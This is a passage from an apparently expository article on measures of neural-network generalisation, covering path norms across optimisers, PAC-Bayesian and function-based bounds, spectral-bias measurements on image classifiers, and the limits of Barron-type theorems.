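| Adam | 0.001 | starts between 10⁵ and 10⁶ and falls by four orders of magnitude |

Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Test error was similar in all three cases. Dividing by √n lowers the measure only 22-fold over this range, so most of the fall in the last row comes from the weights. With few examples, reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold raised the path norm roughly a millionfold. Dividing by the margin did not remove the differences.

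The trend during training also depended on the optimiser. With SGD, the network reached 100 percent training accuracy after 27 passes through the data, and the path norm then declined slowly. With Adam at the same learning rate, the network took 114 passes, and the path norm kept rising afterwards.

The reversal was even clearer with label noise. Zhang and Louis trained on 10,000 examples and randomised a growing share of the labels. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm lay between 10⁴ and 10⁵ and fell as the labels became noisier. At a learning rate of 0.1, it was close to zero and rose with label noise. The 2017 finding that random labels lead to larger norms therefore depends on how one trains the network.

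To quantify the problem, they compared pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. They varied the learning rate, optimiser, stopping rule and random seed for three architectures on two datasets. The path norm typically differed by a factor of 2.9 within a pair. The factor was 4.8 for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, but only 1.3 for Network-in-Network, a smaller convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues had tested the path norm using a network of that type on CIFAR-10, a setting where the norm is unusually stable.

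The spectral product was far less stable, with a typical factor of about 10²³ for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Multiplying across 50 layers amplifies small differences, so a factor of 3 in each layer is enough to produce this. The number of parameters was stable because training doesn't change it, but it is a poor predictor of generalisation, so stability alone doesn't make a measure useful.

### Is the function changing as well?

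One objection is that a good measure should depend on the optimiser, because the optimiser influences which solution training selects. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change if the function changes. But two networks can have the same test error and still compute different functions with different norms, as the curves through a few points did. Equal test error therefore doesn't by itself show that the measure changed for no good reason.

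Zhang and Louis's result for linear regression illustrates how a real difference in the solution can change the trend of a norm. Suppose training selects the exact fit with the smallest ℓ_p norm, which is built from the p-th powers of the weights, and we then measure the ℓ_r norm of that fit. For p between 1 and 2, the ℓ_r norm keeps growing with the number of training examples if r is below 2(p − 1), and levels off if r is above it. For r = 1.2, the norm grows if p = 2 but levels off if p = 1.5. They suggest, but don't prove, that changing the optimiser may have a similar effect on ResNet-50.

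A second argument does keep the function fixed. If normalisation makes a network's output independent of the overall scale of its weights, multiplying all the weights by c divides the gradient by c. A step size c² times as large then produces the same relative change. Zhang and Louis extend this idea to prove that training with a fixed learning rate and weight decay produces exactly the same function at each step as a second run with an exponentially growing learning rate and adjusted weight decay. After t steps, the second run's weights are larger by a factor of α^(−t), for some α below 1.

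For example, with momentum 0.9, a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.0005, the theorem allows α = 0.9995. After 10,000 steps, the weights are then about 150 times as large as in ordinary training, although the two networks give the same output for every input. In a test on MNIST, path norms rose by many orders of magnitude as the growth rate increased, while the test error stayed near 10 percent.

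### Bounds based on functions or on noise in the weights

Zhang and Louis compare the path norm with a bound that Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis published in 2020, which doesn't use the trained weights at all. Let P be the probability that a network with random weights classifies all n training examples correctly. With two classes and a confidence level of 95 percent for each of two random choices, the error ε satisfies

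−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + 6)/(n − 1)

For n = 10,000 and P = e^(−1000), this gives an error of at most 9.7 percent. If the labels are random and every labelling is equally likely, P is 2^(−10,000) and the bound is 50 percent, the same as guessing. The bound is therefore low if random networks tend to produce functions that fit the data.

In practice, one estimates P from a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. The resulting bound rose steadily with label noise and correctly ordered MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 by difficulty. In another test, Zhang and Louis rearranged the pixels of every MNIST image in the same way, which makes no difference to a fully connected network. The test error stayed near 3 percent and the bound at 14.2 percent. With a different random rearrangement for the training and test images, the error rose to about 50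 percent and the bound to 53 percent.

The bound is stable partly because it leaves out training. It can't show why one optimiser does better than another, or how much a network gains by learning features. It applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, not to the trained network. Learned features have their largest advantage when the target has a hidden direction, and the bound would miss that advantage.

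This bound is PAC-Bayesian, so it considers a distribution over functions or weights instead of a single network. The penalty depends on how far this distribution is from a reference distribution fixed before training. Versions based on weights add random noise to the trained weights. If the noise is unlikely to change any output by more than a quarter of the margin, the guarantee also covers the trained network without noise. The penalty is smaller when more noise can be added within this limit.

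An earlier bound of this kind uses noise of the same size for every weight. It contains the quantity

Φ = (product of all ‖W‖²) × (sum of |W|²/‖W‖² over the layers)

For the tiny network above, Φ = 2 × 3 = 6. Rescaling one unit, as in the third column of the table, increases Φ to 203 without changing the function. The main part of the bound contains √Φ, so it rises by a factor of 5.8.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) allows the noise to differ between weights. A sensitivity matrix describes how strongly changes in the weights affect the output, and minimising the penalty for a given matrix yields the best noise distribution. Different assumptions about the matrix give several earlier bounds as special cases, and new ones that are comparable or tighter.

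A tighter bound isn't necessarily a better explanation. Zhang and Louis examined some of the tightest PAC-Bayesian bounds, which first compress the network. The complexity term hardly changed with the number of examples. Most of the bound came from the compressed network's training error, which was large even though ordinary networks can fit their training data almost perfectly. Yi and colleagues' bounds also use the trained weights, so they may be tight without being stable across optimisers.

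### Frequency measurements on image classifiers

Researchers can study the trained function directly, without its weights, by analysing its frequencies. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, developed two methods for doing this with images. In one, which extends the earlier MNIST noise tests to ten classes, they make the confidence of each training label vary as a wave across the space of images and record how readily the network learns the wave.

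The other method blends one test image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and records the network's output at each step. A Fourier transform of these outputs shows how much of their variation is at high frequencies. The CIFAR-10 result is an average over 2,000 paths between images of the same class and 9,000 between images of different classes.

Modern convolutional networks showed spectral bias. They learned low-frequency waves almost immediately, but had not learned waves of sufficiently high frequency after 250 passes through the data. Larger networks learned a given high-frequency wave more easily. But during training, the frequency of the learned function rose only on paths between classes, and fell on paths within a class.

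The same pattern appeared across the six CIFAR-10 architectures. More accurate networks had lower frequencies within classes and higher frequencies between them. Longer training, more examples, better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and self-distillation (training on the outputs of an earlier copy of the network) had similar effects. Overall, the better networks had higher frequencies, so a low average frequency isn't a sign of good generalisation, which seems to depend on where the function changes.

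This measurement is promising, but nobody has shown that it predicts generalisation better than norms do. It was tested on six architectures, far fewer than the 2,187 networks studied by Jiang and colleagues. The method also requires the correct classes of test images to sort the paths. If a network misclassifies only one end of a path within a class, its output must change along that path, so the measurement may be partly related to accuracy by construction.

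Several later studies measure a different kind of frequency, the amount of fine detail in the image itself. A network can depend on fine detail even if its output changes slowly as the image changes, or on coarse patterns even if its output changes quickly. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found a connection between the two. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 most easily learned label noise that varied along the coarse patterns common in natural images. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) measures the share of a model's sensitivity that comes from the lowest quarter of image frequencies.

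*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) tested networks on images with either the coarse or the fine detail removed and compared the results with several kinds of generalisation. Neither these frequency biases nor a preference for shape over texture was enough to predict generalisation overall.

One reason may be that an image frequency that helps on one dataset can be misleading on another. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) found that networks sometimes recognise a class by a few characteristic frequencies. If these shortcuts also work on a second dataset, the network seems to generalise better than it does. Larger networks and data augmentation didn't necessarily prevent these shortcuts.

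### Why this doesn't refute Barron-type theorems

Barron's theorem and its successors concern the norm of the target, which doesn't depend on the optimiser. A change in Adam's learning rate raised ResNet-50's path norm a millionfold without changing the target, which was the correct labelling of the clothing pictures. Even for a two-layer network, the path norm is only an upper bound on the trained function's variation norm.

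The theorems also guarantee only that a small norm gives a small gap, not that a large norm gives a large one. If two networks have bounds of 50 and 500 on an error rate that can't exceed 1, both bounds hold, but they don't predict which network will have the lower error. A rank correlation therefore tests a stronger claim than the theorems make.

The training procedures differ too. The a priori bounds assume an exact minimiser of a penalised training error, whereas Jiang and colleagues, and Zhang and Louis, trained deep convolutional networks with SGD or Adam and stopped at a chosen accuracy or loss. No theorem guarantees that the norms of these networks are close to the smallest norm that fits the data.

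The results weaken the idea from 2014 that deep networks generalise *because* training finds solutions of small norm. For this to be true of image classifiers, both the correct function and the trained function must have small norms. We can't establish either from the measured path norms. We would need the norms of the functions themselves, but nobody has a practical way to compute these for functions of thousands of pixels.
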